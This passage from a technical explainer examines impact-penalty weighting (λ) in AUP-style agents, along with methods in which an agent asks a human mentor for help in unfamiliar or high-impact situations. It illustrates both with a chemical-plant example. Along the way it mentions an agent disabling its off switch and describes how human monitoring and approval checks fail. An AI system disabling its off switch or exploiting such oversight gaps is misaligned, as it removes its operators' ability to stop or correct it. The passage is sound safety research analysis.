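Scoring the two states separately also adds noise. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. Two equally good rooms will then receive scores that differ by about 3.4 points on average. With λ = 1 and all changes counted, the robot's average penalty for a harmless action would be larger than the 2 points that separate the straight route from the detour. Showing the language model both descriptions together and asking only for the difference might reduce the error, since any tendency to score high or low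 would affect both rooms.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* already has much of this structure and can take its scores from a smaller language model. But those scores need not estimate what anyone could still achieve from a state, and a language model that scores only the immediate result of an action would miss delayed damage. Researchers would need a world with both valuable and worthless objects to test whether a language model's judgements improve on random or equal weights.

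## Can a heavier penalty or a human check make up for wrong values?

Some of the values will be wrong, whatever source the designer uses for them. The designer can guard against these errors without finding them, either by raising the penalty weight λ, which makes the agent more reluctant to change anything, or by having the agent stop and ask a person.

### What λ means

Turner and colleagues wrote that λ loosely represents how wrong the designer believes the reward function might be. A designer fully confident in the reward function would set λ to 0, and one with serious doubts would set it high. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar Bayesian reading, in which the penalty encodes a prior belief and λ controls how far the agent may depart from that belief.

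λ also converts between units, so nobody can infer the designer's doubts from its value alone. Turner and colleagues proved that if a designer multiplies the task reward by some factor, λ must be multiplied by the same factor to keep the best policy the same. Their gridworld agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal, with a default λ of 0.67. If the goal had been worth 50 points, the same caution would have required a λ of 33.5, with no change in the designer's beliefs.

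Lindner and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of a limit on impact. Suppose the designer wants to keep measured impact at or below 5. There is often a λ at which the penalised agent behaves exactly like one that obeys this limit. That λ is roughly the extra task reward the agent could earn if the limit were one unit looser. This interpretation suits a designer who knows how much damage is tolerable but not how heavily to penalise each unit of it.

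### Underestimated harms and missing ones

On either reading, λ multiplies the whole penalty, so it can't change which of two harms gets the larger penalty. That is why no value of λ made the chemical plant choose the harmless gas when the penalty measured mass.

A larger λ can compensate for a harm that the values underestimate. Suppose the harm from reaction C's compound is valued at 2 points instead of 60. C then scores 11 − 2λ and the harmless reaction B scores 10, so the system chooses B for any λ above 0.5. If a harmful action earns g points more than a harmless alternative and has a measured impact of d, λ must exceed g/d. A smaller measured impact therefore requires a larger λ, which also raises every other penalty. At λ = 30, the compound's penalty would be the correct 60 points, but the system would also lose 30 points for any harmless change that the values wrongly score at 1.

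If the values give the compound no weight, d is 0 for reaction C and no λ is large enough to penalize it. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 lowers reaction A's score from −30 to −39,990 but leaves C's at 11. A large λ doesn't make the system stop the plant either, because stopping scores only 0.

### Finding a usable λ

Armstrong and Levinstein considered the obvious way to choose λ, which is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI does something useful. They thought this was unsafe because the designer might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size.

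For example, suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan with an impact of 5, or follow a drastic plan that earns 10 points and has an impact of 10. The range of useful λ depends on what the careful plan earns:

| Reward for the careful plan | λ at which the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 5.1 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 4 | None |

In the second case, lowering λ from 1.05 to 0.95 would switch the agent from inaction to the drastic plan. In the third case, lowering λ in smaller steps wouldn't help, because the agent switches directly from inaction to the drastic plan at λ = 1. A firm limit of 5 on impact would make the agent choose the careful plan in all three cases, including the third, where no λ would.

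Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that a safe range might not exist because people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had done something. This could affect later AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI could predict those effects, any visible action would count as high-impact.

The AUP experiments are more encouraging about tuning, at least in small worlds. In the Options gridworld, side effects returned when λ was small. Turner and colleagues concluded that a designer could apparently lower λ until the agent became effective. They also found that with λ above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal.

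This limit follows from the AUP formula. A move that ends the episode loses all the auxiliary value summed in SCALE, so the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is 1 and the agent's reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, or 0.33 points at the default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the reward is negative and the agent does better by waiting, which carries no penalty.

The limit is unrelated to side effects, since the agent loses its auxiliary values by finishing, whether or not it has damaged anything. It also casts doubt on one apparent success. The model-free agent left its off switch alone only when λ was above 1, but reaching the goal then had negative value, so the agent probably had no reason to disable the switch.

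In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues dropped SCALE, so the values of λ aren't comparable with those from the gridworlds. On the easy building task, they tried final values of 0.1 (the default), 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent was more cautious at 0.5 than at 0.1, but as λ rose further, it stopped moving entirely, which made it useless. The useful range of λ was therefore not extremely narrow on this task.

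Turner and colleagues also raised λ gradually during training, starting at 0.001, so that the agent could learn the task first and then learn to do it with less damage. They say that an agent facing too large a λ has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. Some of the inaction at high λ may therefore reflect how the agent learned rather than what the best policy would be. Unlike a schedule that starts with a high λ and lowers it, theirs provides the least protection early in training, which is acceptable in a game but not in a working chemical plant.

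Trial runs can help a designer choose λ only if somebody notices the damage. Turner and colleagues warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. They also noted that when a penalty reduces performance, competition may tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) describes a variant of AUP that uses evaluators' scores instead of value functions. It raises λ after observed losses and lowers it when none are observed. Its guarantee limits only the long-run rate of recorded losses. If nobody detected a leak, λ would still fall.

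### Treating the penalty as a question

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could treat a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. They think this could be especially helpful when the task reward and the penalty conflict.

Armstrong's three buckets show what a human check would add. Kicking any of them had the same measured impact, about 4.7, so no λ could separate the ordinary water from the widow's bath water. A robot that asks whenever the impact exceeds 3 would ask about all three buckets. The owner of the ordinary one would allow the kick, and the widow would refuse. Similarly, a system that found a way to capture carbon could ask for permission even if its penalty counted all changes as bad, so overestimating the impact would lead to an unnecessary question instead of a missed opportunity.

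The designer still has to choose a threshold. If it is too low, people may be asked so many questions that they start approving plans without reading them. The method also relies on the penalty to identify what to ask about. Reaction C has a measured impact of 0, so it would never trigger a question, just as Zhang and colleagues' robot never asks about features missing from its list.

### Asking when something is new

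An agent could instead ask for help in unfamiliar situations, even if its values give no warning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that can defer to a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that chooses the next action for it. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It considers enough of the most probable models to cover a fraction β of its total belief, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It tends to defer when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that plan, and always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

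Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also proved that, as β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent won't be the first to cause a given event that has never happened before. Nobody has to describe the event beforehand or recognise it immediately.

For each event, the proof uses a second model of the world that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Suppose the event is "the plant runs reaction C". Until C runs, no observation can distinguish the two models. If β is high enough to keep the agent considering the second model, running C has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide.

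The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial probability. If that probability is one in a million, lowering the bound to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999. An agent that pessimistic would also hesitate to run the harmless reaction B, or to capture carbon, until the mentor had done it.

The results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the candidates the agent considers, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. The calculation is also intractable in general, so the agent is a theoretical ideal.

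*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the calculation over possible worlds with a measure of similarity. The agent asks the mentor for help when its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor demonstrated the action it is about to take. It learns only from these demonstrations and never observes how risky an action was. The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation changes the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

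This assumption isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would, because small risks accumulate. With a 0.5 per cent risk at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 0.7 per cent. Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that the class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Then, as the run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

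That paper covered safety alone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states where some actions can't be undone. To show why such agents need help, they describe one with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without a mentor or other information. Under their assumptions, an agent that can ask a mentor for help earns an average reward per step that approaches the mentor's.

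Plaut and colleagues contrast their approach with performance guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's, which compare the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has already reached. By that standard, an agent that has ruined everything can be judged successful, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the two from the same initial state, so irreversible mistakes count against the agent.

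The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. In the bound for avoiding catastrophe, this share shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, a run has to be about four million times longer to halve the share. This is an upper bound, so an agent might ask less often in practice.

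### Who notices the missing harm?

Neither approach needs a list of harms, but both depend on the mentor. Suppose the mentor at the chemical plant doesn't know that reaction C's compound is poisonous and runs C because it makes more product. An agent that also runs C still meets its guarantee, which only compares it with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues argued in 2024 that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it might be better to abandon an application if no such mentor exists.

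A mentor who chooses actions may still be easier to find than one who can judge the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person monitoring an agent might not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even one so complicated that the person would never stumble into it. This is a problem for Lindner and colleagues' proposal if the person only approves or rejects the agent's suggestions, but less so if the person takes over and does the job their own way.

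The agent also has to recognise when a situation is new. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would treat the second spot as familiar when it should ask for help. The agent needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar states, though not a complete description of what matters. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting such states is far from trivial.

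A designer could have the agent ask a mentor when either the measured impact or the unfamiliarity is high. The agent might then ask the first time it considered reaction C, because the reaction is new, even though the measured impact would be low. This would not help with a harm that is already routine. If the operators have been leaking a colourless poison into the groundwater for years, the measured impact is zero and the situation looks familiar. Even if the agent did ask, a mentor who didn't know about the poison would tell it to carry on.
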